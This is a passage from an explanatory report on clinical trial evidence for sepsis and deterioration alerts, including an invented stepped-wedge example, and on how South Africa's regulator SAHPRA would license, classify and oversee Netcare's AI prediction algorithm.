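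## What trials of similar alerts have found

Netcare has not published a comparison of patients whose doctors see its algorithm's warnings with similar patients whose doctors don't, but researchers have made such comparisons for other alerts. Two large trials reported fewer deaths with alerts. Smaller trials were inconclusive, and few trials of any size took place in intensive care.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

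Comparing patients before and after an alert is introduced, as Netcare most likely did, often gives impressive results. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), an American hospital group, announced that the death rate among high-risk patients at 11 of its hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after it introduced an AI early warning system. The system may have caused some of that drop, but hospitals that install an alert often also train nurses, write new treatment protocols and hold meetings about sepsis, and any of these could save lives without the software.

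An alert can also lower the death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis just by making doctors look harder for it, which adds milder cases. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* reports that recorded sepsis diagnoses rose on wards in Lausanne that used a new AI programme, but not on other wards. The researchers also had an algorithm identify sepsis cases, and deaths among those cases fell on the programme's wards but not on the others. This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after figure.

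Comparison with control wards can also make an apparent benefit much less certain. After a Canadian hospital launched CHARTwatch, a deterioration alert, its death rate fell. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, an October 2026 review, the estimated effect could no longer be distinguished from zero once researchers accounted for the change on wards without the alert.

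Some researchers instead compare patients whose alerts staff acted on with patients whose alerts they didn't. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,906 Korean ward patients with high-risk alerts. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours, and 1.06% of those patients had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the rest. But a patient whose heart stopped before staff could respond would probably be counted in the second group, which makes acting on alerts look more useful than it is.

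Studies of TREWS, an American sepsis alert, have a similar weakness. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours, but notes that the quick responses were not randomly assigned. Clinicians may have responded fastest to patients whose sepsis was easy to recognise and treat.

### How a stepped-wedge trial works

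In a stepped-wedge trial, all wards start without the alert, and a few switch to it in each period, in random order, until every ward has it. Netcare's single launch date largely ruled out this design.

The table shows deaths in an invented trial with three wards, each treating 1,000 patients per period. The alert really prevents a fifth of deaths, but a flu outbreak makes periods 3 and 4 more dangerous for everybody.

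| Ward | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 24 (alert) | 32 (alert) | 32 (alert) |
| B | 30 | 30 | 32 (alert) | 32 (alert) |
| C | 30 | 30 | 40 | 32 (alert) |

In period 2, wards with the alert had 24 deaths and wards without it had 30. In period 3, they had 32 and 40. This benefit almost disappears in the combined totals because most of the patients with the alert came during the outbreak. Overall, 184 of 6,000 patients with the alert died (3.1%), compared with 190 of 6,000 without it (3.2%).

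Researchers use a statistical model to make this correction across all wards and periods at once. The correction works well if the outbreak affects all wards about equally. If the hospital had sent most of its flu patients to ward C in period 3, the researchers would need to include that in the model, or they would attribute to the alert a difference that the flu caused.

### The SCREEN trial

The SCREEN trial, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2024, tested an alert based on qSOFA, the score that Netcare's algorithm forecasts. Researchers randomised 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals and ran the trial from October 2019 to July 2021. Five wards at a time switched to the alert, at first every two months.

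The software checked each patient's records and issued an alert when readings from within 12 hours added up to a qSOFA score of 2 or more. On wards that had not yet switched, it generated the same alerts but did not show them to staff. On the others, a pop-up message prompted the nurse to notify a doctor and the doctor to record whether the patient seemed to have sepsis. The nurse in charge of the ward also got a notification on a mobile device.

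The trial included 60,055 patients, 29,442 of them on wards with visible alerts. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises intensive care trials, reports these main results. An adjusted ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with visible alerts, after correcting for differences between wards and periods.

| Outcome | Visible alerts | Silent alerts | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
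| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
| New multidrug-resistant organisms | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.99) |
| Admission to intensive care | 6.0% | 5.1% | 1.03 (0.94 to 1.13) |
| New kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| "Code blue" emergency calls | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
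| New *Clostridioides difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |

The raw death rates were practically the same, and the 15% reduction appears only after adjustment. The flu problem from the invented trial could easily explain this. Wards got the alert as the pandemic progressed, and 11.8% of the patients with visible alerts had COVID-19 on admission, against 5.2% of the others. These sicker patients might have died more often without the alert. But the result depends heavily on how well the adjustment accounted for the pandemic, which did not affect all wards equally. The hospitals turned some into COVID-19 wards and others into temporary intensive care units, and the researchers excluded the temporary units' data for those periods.

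The adjusted figure implies one death prevented for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 deaths in the whole visible-alert group. It is worth checking whether the changes in treatment could have achieved that. Among patients who triggered an alert, the visible version had these effects:

- 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, up from 6.8%.
- 14.2% had a lactate test within 12 hours, up from 10.3%. (Lactate rises when tissues are short of oxygen.)
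- 60.3% had blood cultures during their ward stay, up from 49.9%.
- 80.8% started new antibiotics during their ward stay, up from 72.2%.

The last difference amounts to about 370 extra patients on antibiotics among the 4,299 in this group. To prevent 143 deaths, the antibiotics alone would have had to save more than one in three of those extra patients, which is hard to believe. Some of the benefit may have come from fluids, closer observation and earlier antibiotics for patients who would have received them anyway, but the true effect is probably smaller than 15%.

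The estimates of harm come from the same kind of adjusted model as the estimate for deaths, so anyone who accepts the estimate for deaths can't simply dismiss the estimated 20% rise in kidney replacement therapy. It isn't obvious how an alert would cause kidney failure, and the rise may be due to COVID-19, which often damages the kidneys. If so, the adjustment for COVID-19 was incomplete, and the estimate for deaths may also be wrong, perhaps understating the alert's benefit.

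The rise in *C. difficile* is easier to explain, because this bacterium causes severe diarrhoea, often after antibiotics have killed off competing gut bacteria. But resistant organisms became less common, and patients with visible alerts spent no more days on antibiotics overall.

### How far SCREEN applies to Netcare

A qSOFA of 2 triggers the SCREEN alert and is also the event that Netcare's algorithm predicts. SCREEN is therefore some evidence that drawing attention to this threshold can help patients, even though qSOFA is a mediocre predictor of death.

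In SCREEN, the alert came once the patient's score had reached the threshold, so it could be wrong about sepsis but not about the score. Netcare's algorithm is meant to give a warning hours earlier, which leaves more time for treatment, but it will sometimes be wrong about the score too. Doctors may also feel less pressure to act on a forecast than on blood pressure that is already low.

Staffing and equipment differ even more. SCREEN took place on general wards, where nurses recorded vital signs every four hours and the coma scale every 12. The readings behind an alert could be in the record for hours before anyone looked at them together. In intensive care, a monitor shows vital signs continuously and a nurse is usually nearby, so an alert should find fewer patients whom staff have missed.

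An alert could prevent more deaths per patient in intensive care, however, because death is more common there. If 15% of intensive care patients die, a 15% relative reduction would prevent one death for every 44 patients, compared with one for every 206 in SCREEN.

The Saudi hospitals also required staff to respond to alerts. Nurses acknowledged the alert for about 73% of patients who had a visible one, and doctors did so for 72%. Managers received regular reports on how their wards were doing. Netcare has described nothing similar, and a hospital that copied only the software from SCREEN would have little reason to expect the same result.

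### Trials in intensive care

Few trials have tested sepsis or deterioration alerts in intensive care. The most recent published trial described here tested NAVOY Sepsis, an algorithm from the company AlgoDx that uses vital signs, blood gases and laboratory results. Between December 2020 and September 2021, researchers at Skåne University Hospital in Malmö, Sweden, randomised 304 intensive care patients to two groups. The algorithm ran for both groups, but staff could see its alerts for only one.

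The NAVOY trial was designed mainly to measure the algorithm's accuracy, rather than to test whether its alerts help. The registry entry, reproduced in Syfrah (2020), lists accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in the silent group as the only primary outcomes. Because doctors did not see the alerts in that group, their responses could not distort the accuracy figures, as they have at Netcare since it launched its algorithm. Three hours before sepsis began, NAVOY had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78%.

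That is a sounder test of accuracy than Thiele and colleagues' test on old records, because the algorithm made its predictions live on newly admitted patients. It still provides little evidence about whether patients benefited. If 20% of patients normally die, a trial with about 152 patients in each group would reliably detect a benefit only if the alert cut the death rate to about 9%.

An earlier trial of InSight, a machine-learning sepsis alert, in intensive care reported a benefit of roughly that size. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* reports that 9.0% of patients in the InSight group died in hospital, against 21.3% of the others, and that the average hospital stay was 10.3 days instead of 13.0. The guideline panel found no other randomised trial of an AI sepsis alert. Deaths were only a secondary outcome, and the reduction of more than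 half is much larger than most intensive care treatments achieve, so chance probably contributed a good deal.

Two older trials of simpler electronic sepsis tools in intensive care, with 442 and 417 patients, found no difference in deaths. Patients in the 442-patient trial didn't get new antibiotics any sooner, and the 417-patient trial found no difference in how quickly staff completed the recommended treatment. Both trials were too small to rule out a modest benefit, but their results fit the idea that intensive care staff often notice sepsis without help.

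### Trials of machine-learning alerts in other wards

The most encouraging result for machine learning comes from CONCERN, an alert based on what nurses record. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to take extra readings and add comments, often before the vital signs change much. The model detects these patterns and shows a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list, much like Soteria's colours.

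*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomised 74 units, including 21 intensive care units, at four American hospitals. Among 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55% with the alert and 0.95% without it, or one death prevented for every 250 patients.

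The analysis followed each patient only until the first death, sepsis, cardiac arrest or unplanned move to intensive care. A patient who moved to intensive care and died there a week later apparently did not count as a death. Unplanned moves were 25% more likely with the alert, so more of that group's later deaths may have gone uncounted. This could explain part of the difference in deaths, though the extra moves may also have saved lives by getting patients into intensive care sooner.

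CONCERN also works quite differently from Netcare's algorithm, which leaves out what nurses have noticed. Rossetti said that CONCERN would not work without nurses' expert opinions, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

The newest review of randomised trials, *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It combined trials from emergency departments and ordinary wards and excluded those that took place only in intensive care. The table gives the odds of each outcome relative to usual care, with 95% intervals.

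| Type of system | Death | Unplanned move to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts based on fixed rules or scores | 0.91 (0.35 to 2.30) | 1.20 (0.56 to 2.59) |
| Alerts based on predictive models | 1.22 (0.61 to 2.31) | 0.95 (0.58 to 1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 (0.36 to 1.29) | 0.70 (0.37 to 1.28) |

Only six trials, with 13,716 observations between them, contributed to the results for deaths. The intervals for those results are so wide that predictive models could cut the odds of death by more than a third or double them. Yin and colleagues rated their confidence in every comparison as very low and concluded that trials so far can't show whether the alerts work.

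The table leaves out SCREEN and CONCERN, each over four times that size, because SCREEN counted deaths over 90 days instead of 30 and CONCERN mixed ordinary wards with intensive care. When Yin and colleagues added SCREEN in a separate analysis, the odds ratio for rule-based alerts became 0.86, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.41. The interval stayed wide because their model allows for real differences between systems and hospitals, so one large trial can't establish what alerts do in general. They also report that CONCERN's ratio for length of stay was corrected from 0.91 in the early version of the paper to 0.96, which means stays were about 4% shorter.

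Reviews that include weaker studies tend to be more favourable. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts (95% interval 9% to 29%). Differences in study design probably explain some of the gap between the two reviews, given the problems with before-and-after comparisons. Results from poorer countries, where staff have less equipment, are no better. None of the five studies of bedside scores in *Vital sign-based Early Warning Scores in low- and middle-income countries* found a significant difference in deaths.

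The evidence that alerts speed up treatment is better, though the gain is sometimes very small. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial in a Thai hospital in which a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68% and cut the median wait from 50 minutes to 46. In an American emergency department, a sepsis flag that also notified a pharmacist cut the median wait from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent more of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days compared with 22.5). The pharmacist's involvement may have contributed as much to these improvements as the flag did.

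The University of Maryland is running a larger trial of two machine-learning scores, SEPSys, which predicts sepsis, and RESCUE. The stepped-wedge trial covers eight hospitals and a planned 150,000 patients, and its factorial design allows researchers to estimate the effect of each score. According to the registry record, *UMMS Sepsis Early Prediction Score (SEPSys) and RESCUE Score Combined Clinical Trial*, the trial began in January 2026 and two of the hospitals were recruiting by May. The researchers expect to finish collecting data on the main outcome in November 2027.

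*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the plan for another stepped-wedge trial, in South Korea. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, a Korean medical AI company.

### Does accuracy survive a move to new hospitals?

A trial result applies only to hospitals where the alert is roughly as accurate as it was in the trial. Sepsis Watch, a neural network that Duke University Hospital in North Carolina has used since 2018, was not much less accurate when it was tested in Ohio. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues applied it to 205,005 visits to four emergency departments there, without refitting it to local data. Its AUC was between 0.91 and 0.96, and the several figures they give for Duke range from 0.83 to 0.94.

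The number of alerts depended on the threshold each department set. At the busiest department, a low threshold caught nearly every case of sepsis but produced 147 alerts a day, of which about 1 in 47 was correct. When thresholds were set so that one alert in five was correct, the model caught 76% of cases there but only 27% at a smaller department.

Valan and colleagues give two figures for the workload at that stricter threshold, 7 alerts a day in one passage and 29 in another, for nearly the same setting. If sepsis was as common at the busiest department as in the four overall, the figure should be about 21. A hospital planning its staffing would want this discrepancy explained. The study used old records, so it does not show whether patients in Ohio would benefit.

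The Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with a widely used American medical record system, performed much worse outside the setting where it was developed. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that in an external test on 38,455 hospital stays, the model had an AUC of 0.63, caught 33% of sepsis cases, and was correct in only 12% of its alarms.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the sepsis model's second version on 31,951 hospital stays. When they gave each patient a single score, the highest before sepsis began, the AUC was 0.86. When they counted every prediction separately, which is closer to what a nurse sees during a shift, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the share of correct alarms fell from 14.5% to 4%. The published AUC of 0.81 for Netcare's algorithm also rests on one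 prediction per patient, but that prediction comes from a fixed time rather than a peak, so the AUC might fall less if every prediction were counted.

### Why an accurate alert may not help

An alert can save a patient only if staff didn't already know the patient was deteriorating, they respond, and early treatment works. If the published network monitored 1,000 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate in the next ten hours, it would flag about 43 of those 50. Suppose staff are already worried about half of the 43, which leaves about 21. If doctors act on two thirds of the remaining alerts, and early treatment prevents the crisis in one case out of five, about three patients benefit. Apart from the 43, these numbers are invented, but only very optimistic ones would bring the result above 20.

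In SCREEN, staff often knew without an alert that a patient needed treatment. On wards where alerts were hidden from staff, 72% of the patients who triggered one started new antibiotics during their ward stay. Showing staff the alert could have brought treatment forward for these patients, but it could not have been the reason they were treated.

Accuracy figures can hide this problem. For Sepsis Watch, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a blood culture, which doctors usually do because they suspect an infection. The other signs could appear up to 24 hours after the order, so part of the model's average warning time of about four hours may have come after a doctor already suspected an infection. This is less of a concern for Netcare's algorithm because neither its inputs nor its outcome includes a doctor's order, but a nurse watching the monitor can see all four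 vital signs it uses.

Staff sometimes don't respond to alerts, because of alarm fatigue or because nobody is clearly responsible. In the Korean study of answered alerts, staff reassessed or treated fewer than half of the flagged patients within a day. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a July 2026 review, suggests that the main obstacle may now be fitting alerts into hospital work, including who receives them and what the recipients must do, rather than building the models.

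Antibiotics can stop a bacterial infection, but a patient with advanced cancer or a failing heart may deteriorate even if staff respond promptly. It is also hard to know which part of a response works. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a Korean study of an alert introduced in stages, found 22% fewer deaths among sepsis patients after adjustment. But antibiotic changes came only 2.6 hours earlier among patients with alerts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Either the alert helped in some way the researchers didn't measure, or something else reduced the deaths.

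False alarms can also harm patients. In the example of 1,000 patients, the network would flag about 317 who would stay stable. If one in 20 of those alarms led a doctor to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics, 16 patients would get them, five times as many as the three who benefited. Most would be unharmed, but a few might have an allergic reaction or kidney damage, or catch *C. difficile*. The risk is greater if doctors think of the tool as a sepsis alarm, because antibiotics are then the obvious response to a red number.

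## South Africa's rules for medical AI and the licence decision

A licence from SAHPRA would allow Netcare to import and distribute TCC's algorithm, but it would not mean that the regulator had checked whether the algorithm works. South African law allows SAHPRA to license the companies that handle medical devices and, separately, to register the devices themselves. For nearly all devices, it has so far only licensed the companies.

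### What the licence certifies

Since 2017, companies have needed an establishment licence to make, import or sell medical devices in South Africa, except for the simplest products, such as bandages. A manufacturer's licence covers design, production, import and sale. A distributor's licence covers import, export and distribution, and a wholesaler's covers storing devices and selling them to retailers. Netcare appears to want a distributor's licence, because TCC is a German company and someone in South Africa has to import its software.

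The licence has a modest purpose. According to SAHPRA's *Guideline for a License to Manufacture, Import, Export or Distribute Medical Devices* (2023), it lets the regulator know who makes and imports devices and in which risk classes, and it sets criteria for imports. A licensed company has named a responsible person, listed its devices and described its procedures for things like complaints and recalls. Licensed South African manufacturers can also show export certificates to foreign buyers, but SAHPRA's *FAQs* state that it has not assessed the safety and performance of the devices on them.

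SAHPRA examines a few products more closely. Companies that list test kits for HIV, COVID-19 or mpox must also submit a technical dossier with clinical data. No such rule exists for software that predicts deterioration.

SAHPRA's September 2025 guidance on medical AI, MD08, requires every AI device to have SAHPRA's authorisation before anyone in South Africa may use it. A company gets this authorisation by applying for an establishment licence and putting the device on its device list, although the requirement can sound like approval of the device itself.

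### Has product registration begun?

It had not begun by the autumn of 2026, though SAHPRA had been preparing for more than two years. SAHPRA (2024) invited licensed companies to join a voluntary feasibility study, which had one route for imported devices and another for local ones. SAHPRA wanted 32 products for HIV and tuberculosis but received 22, according to Mondaq's *2025 recap innovation AI and evolving compliance in the medical device landscape*. It published its report on the study on 31 March 2026.

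SAHPRA presented a second phase to companies on 8 May, according to the entry for its *Industry Webinar on Upcoming Medical Devices Voluntary Feasibility Study* (2026). SAHPRA's *Expressions of interest* lists the call for participants as closed, with a date of 17 July and an addendum dated 18 September. It also lists a closed call, dated 11 September, for outside experts to review draft Medical Devices Regulations, so the 2016 rules that govern current licences may also change.

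SAHPRA's *Medical Devices* page describes registration as "still in development" and promises a plan to call up devices for registration in stages, by type and class. Parts of the page are years old, but SAHPRA is still recruiting volunteers for a feasibility study, so registration has presumably not started. Mondaq expects a pilot for class D, the highest risk class, to come first. Unless SAHPRA puts Netcare's algorithm in that class, the algorithm may not have to be registered for years.

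### The application, document by document

The FAQs set out what an applicant must send, starting with a cover letter to SAHPRA's chief executive and proof of payment. The parts that matter most are these:

1. The application form is a spreadsheet that asks who the company is, where it operates and what it will do with the devices. The applicant also sends a signed PDF copy with initials on every page.
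2. The authorised representative is a person living in South Africa who answers to SAHPRA for the device, including its performance and safety. The application includes this person's CV. If TCC's algorithm failed at Netcare, SAHPRA would call this person first.
3. The quality manual describes how the company is organised and how it controls its work. SAHPRA's *Guideline on Questions and Answers* (2025) lists facilities, key staff, policies and procedures among its contents. Some of SAHPRA's standard topics, such as temperature control during delivery, make little sense for software. Recalls do matter, because Netcare would need a way to switch off a faulty version in every unit at once.
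4. A certificate under ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in medical device companies, goes in "if applicable".
5. The device list, which is part of the form, gives each device's name or family, its code in an international naming system and its risk class. For classes C and D it also gives the manufacturer's name and address.

If the algorithm is in class C or D, Netcare's device list would have to name its manufacturer, which could show whether the product comes from TCC or from CareExcel, Soteria's owner. The list is not public.

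Netcare probably didn't need its own ISO certificate in August 2026. SAHPRA's *ISO 13485 Certificate as a prerequisite* (2025) phases the requirement in over three years:

| Application | Certificate needed from |
|---|---|
| Renewal of a licence | 1 June 2025 |
| Amendment or notification | 1 June 2027 |
| New licence | 1 April 2028 |

Companies that are still getting certified can instead submit proof of an agreement with a recognised certifier. The dates apply to the South African company, not the developer of an AI device. SAHPRA wants evidence under MD08 that the developer's software development meets the same standard, so TCC would need to show compliance even though Netcare did not yet have to.

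As a licence holder, Netcare would also have to make sure that any company it pays to carry out licensed activities has its own licence. DigitalOn Tech may not need one if it only supports CareOn, but it probably does if it distributes the algorithm to hospitals on Netcare's behalf.

### A new licence, an amendment or a notification?

Netcare says it is applying "to become" the distributor, which suggests it needs a new licence. But a group with 44 hospitals could well already have a distributor's licence for equipment it imports itself. If so, Netcare's application for the algorithm would follow one of the two shorter routes in this table.

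| Route | When a company uses it | How it might apply to Netcare |
|---|---|---|
| New licence | It has no licence of this type | Netcare has never imported devices itself |
| Amendment | The change affects details on the licence, such as the risk classes it covers | Netcare has a licence for class B and adds a class C algorithm |
| Notification | The change affects only the device list | Netcare already has a licence for class C and adds the algorithm to its list |

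SAHPRA reviews each notification and can reject it, but an importer of class C infusion pumps, for example, could add a neural network to its list by the same procedure it would use to add another pump.

SAHPRA says a licence application takes six to eight weeks from submission if the documents are complete and the company answers questions promptly. If reviewers find a gap, the applicant has two working days to respond, though it can ask for an extension. SAHPRA rejects the application if the company doesn't respond.

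A company can't file an amendment, notification or renewal while another application is open. This rule is hard to reconcile with Medical Brief's report of earlier applications for three other models. Netcare might have put all four models on one device list or applied to a body other than SAHPRA, but perhaps it is more likely that the report was loosely worded.

### Which risk class?

SAHPRA classifies devices by risk, from class A (lowest) to class D (highest). The importer or manufacturer proposes a class and gives reasons, and SAHPRA makes the final decision. In MD08, SAHPRA says AI software is "likely" to be in class C or D if it is meant to drive or directly influence clinical decisions and a wrong decision could cause significant harm.

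The second condition is easy to meet, because a doctor who trusts a low percentage might delay treatment for an intensive care patient, and the patient might die.

Whether the algorithm drives decisions is more debatable. MD08 follows the principles of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which national regulators agree on common definitions. The forum classifies medical software by how serious the patient's condition is and whether the software informs a decision, drives it, or diagnoses or treats the patient itself. For critically ill patients, software that only informs decisions is in the second-lowest of four categories, and software that drives them is one category higher.

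Class C seems the best guess. Netcare promotes the algorithm as a way to start therapy hours before a doctor would otherwise see the need, and a doctor who treats on the basis of its prediction has little other evidence. Class B would be hard to reconcile with that publicity, although Netcare could argue that the algorithm only informs doctors, who can examine the patient before acting. Class D would be strict for software that neither diagnoses nor treats.

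The device's class affects what evidence the applicant must provide. For a class B device, SAHPRA's licence guideline requires a certificate of free sale, which shows that the device is legally on the market in the country that makes it. For class C or D, the applicant must also prove that a recognised authority has approved the device. The recognised jurisdictions are Australia, Brazil, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United States. The licence guideline also accepts World Health Organization prequalification, but only for diagnostic tests. The applicant must also be able to provide the full technical documentation if SAHPRA asks.

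The 2023 guideline still refers to the European Union's old Medical Devices Directives, which let manufacturers put much of their software in the lowest class and certify it themselves. MD08 refers to the stricter Medical Device Regulation that replaced them. An AI product with only an old self-certification might therefore meet the 2023 guideline but not MD08.

### SepsisPredict and the European approval

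TCC's SepsisPredict software might supply the foreign approval. It is listed in Europe as a class IIa device, the second-lowest of four classes, and may be the product that Tech.eu described in November 2024 as close to approval.

Europe classifies medical software mainly under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors vital signs is also in class IIb if changes in those signs could put the patient in immediate danger.

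Read literally, Rule 11 would put most sepsis software in class III, because undetected sepsis can kill. European guidance is less strict because, like the international forum's, it also considers how much the software influences the decision. Under that guidance, a sepsis predictor that only informs doctors can fall into class IIa, though this is a lenient reading of the rule. Class IIa corresponds roughly to South Africa's class B, so SAHPRA could classify the same software as higher risk than Europe does.

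The manufacturer of a class IIa device needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that European governments authorise to assess devices. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines the technical files of representative devices. It may not examine every product, though a gap is less likely if the company makes only one or two. A listing shows the device's class, but SAHPRA would need the certificate to see what it covers and how long it is valid.

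No public document shows that SepsisPredict is the product in Netcare's application. SepsisPredict and Netcare's algorithm both come from TCC, and Netcare and the press have often described the algorithm as a sepsis tool. But the published model covers deterioration from any cause, which seems closer to the "Early Deterioration Service" among TCC's planned tools.

The difference could decide Netcare's application. SAHPRA's *Medical Devices Reliance Guideline* (2025), a November draft, describes how the regulator uses other authorities' decisions. For licences it uses verification, which means checking that a class C or D device is essentially the same as the one the foreign authority approved. The manufacturer must confirm this and supply the same documents.

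If the European certificate covers software that TCC trained on German patients to predict sepsis, but Netcare wants to distribute software trained on South African patients to predict a qSOFA of 2, they would be separate devices and the certificate wouldn't cover Netcare's. Under the draft, a device without recognised approval goes to full evaluation, but it is unclear how SAHPRA would do this before product registration begins.

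The check applies only to classes C and D. If Netcare proposed class B, citing the European class, and SAHPRA accepted it, the draft would not require anyone to compare the two products.

### What SAHPRA expects of medical AI

MD08 gives "an ML model that forecasts risk of patient deterioration" as an example of an AI medical device, so it covers Netcare's algorithm. MD08 is the only notice about AI among the entries in SAHPRA's *Communication to industry* from September 2024 to July 2026. SAHPRA acknowledges in the notice that it has not yet developed formal pathways for these devices. The notice combines firm requirements with principles that SAHPRA expects developers to follow.

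The manufacturer must be ready to submit a technical file, which should describe the algorithm's purpose, logic, inputs and outputs, and include a risk analysis, test results and protection against hackers. The published model's inputs, outcome and alarm cut-off are public, but its weights and number of hidden units are not. TCC presumably knows these details for its own product, so the file shouldn't be a serious obstacle.

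SAHPRA's requirements for clinical evidence are harder to meet. It expects manufacturers to validate a device on independent data and to show that it improves patients' outcomes under real-world conditions. Neither kind of evidence is public for this algorithm, though Netcare may have given SAHPRA unpublished results from its clinical study.

SAHPRA asks in particular whether a device trained abroad performs equally well on South Africans. The published model has an unusual advantage here because its data came from patients in Netcare's own hospitals. TCC's product shares this advantage only if it is that model or was developed from it. A version trained in Germany would need a new test in South Africa, and Netcare has the records to run one.

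Developers should also check, where applicable, that the algorithm is accurate across sexes, ages and ethnic groups. The published test is far too small to show this. If women made up the same share of the deteriorating patients in the test as in the whole study, the test included about 14 women who deteriorated. If the network had detected 12 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in women would be 0.60 to 0.96, so it might miss between 4% and 40% of women who deteriorate.

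The algorithm's accuracy should be checked separately for patients with darker skin. It uses blood oxygen saturation, and the fingertip sensors that measure this tend to read slightly too high in these patients, so the algorithm could underestimate their risk. The effect may be small, because oxygen saturation is only one of four inputs, but it could apply to a large share of patients in South Africa.

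### Watching for drift

An algorithm can lose accuracy even if its code doesn't change, a problem called drift. For example, if a hospital buys new monitors that average breathing rates differently, or starts admitting older patients, the readings will no longer resemble the ones the algorithm was trained on. SAHPRA suggests that manufacturers regularly compare a sample of the predictions with what happened to the patients, and count how often doctors disregard the device out of concern.

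For this algorithm, the check would need complete coma scores, since nobody can calculate qSOFA properly without them. Only 2.4% of the patients screened for the 2025 paper had complete enough records. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75%, Netcare would need data on about 113 deteriorations. It could still collect that many in under three months if it has about 49,000 intensive care stays a year, and if the share of usable records and the rate of deterioration match the paper's.

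The algorithm's true starting sensitivity is uncertain, so Netcare would first have to measure it properly. Even then, successful treatment would make some correct alarms look false unless staff recorded what they did after each one. Netcare has not said whether it monitors for drift.

### When is a missed patient an incident?

Licence holders must report adverse events to SAHPRA. For AI devices, these include cases in which the device contributed to harm or could have. MD08 gives the example of software making a wrong diagnosis that delays treatment. SAHPRA also wants manufacturers to encourage hospitals to report erratic behaviour by a device, even if nobody has been hurt.

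This is hard to apply to a forecast, because even a working algorithm misses patients every day. If two thirds of Netcare's roughly 1,000 intensive care beds are full and 5% of patients deteriorate in any ten hours, a sensitivity of 85% implies about 12 missed patients a day. Reporting every one would overwhelm SAHPRA and reveal little. A more sensible rule would cover patients whose doctor held back treatment because the percentage was low, and technical failures such as a score that stops updating. MD08 doesn't make this distinction, and neither company has published its own rule.

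When a fault needs fixing, the licence holder files a report on the corrective action with SAHPRA's device unit, according to SAHPRA's *Contact Details for Guideline No. SAHPGL-MD-03 Medical Device vigilance* (2026). The detailed procedures are changing, and SAHPRA's *Documents for Comments* includes draft guidelines on corrective actions, open for comment until 12 December 2026, and on device recalls, open until 5 January 2027.

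### How SAHPRA treats later changes

TCC can change its algorithm overnight by retraining it, whereas a hospital can expect an infusion pump to work the same way next year. SAHPRA's advice in MD08 is to "lock" the version at the time of licensing and update it only through a controlled process. In 2023, Storm said that TCC's German algorithm "is constantly learning". If he meant that it kept changing after installation, that is hard to reconcile with SAHPRA's advice.

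The table applies MD08 and the licence guideline to changes that Netcare or TCC might want. The right-hand column is an interpretation, because SAHPRA has not ruled on any of these changes.

| Change | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| A security patch that leaves the predictions alone | The company handles it under its own quality system |
| A different alarm cut-off | The company tells SAHPRA, because sensitivity and specificity change |
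| Retraining on newer Netcare patients | The company tells SAHPRA, which may review the new version |
| Use on general wards | The company tells SAHPRA if the approved purpose covers only critical care, since this extends the use |
| Prediction of kidney failure | The company submits a separate device |

The two documents differ on timing. Under the licence guideline, the holder of a licence for a class C or D device has 30 days after a modification to send SAHPRA full information. Under MD08, a company shouldn't make a significant change without notifying SAHPRA. Notifying SAHPRA before the change would satisfy both. The European notified body may also need to review a retrained version, because the version used in Johannesburg has to remain the one approved in Europe.

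Manufacturers can save time with a predetermined change control plan, an idea SAHPRA takes from the American regulator. In the plan, the company describes which changes it expects, what data will trigger them, how it will test each new version and what it will not change. TCC might propose to retrain the network every year on new Netcare patients and release the new version only if its AUC on a separate group is at least as high as before. SAHPRA has no formal scheme yet and is waiting for international guidance, but it wants companies that expect updates to prepare a plan and discuss it with SAHPRA.

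### The planned models

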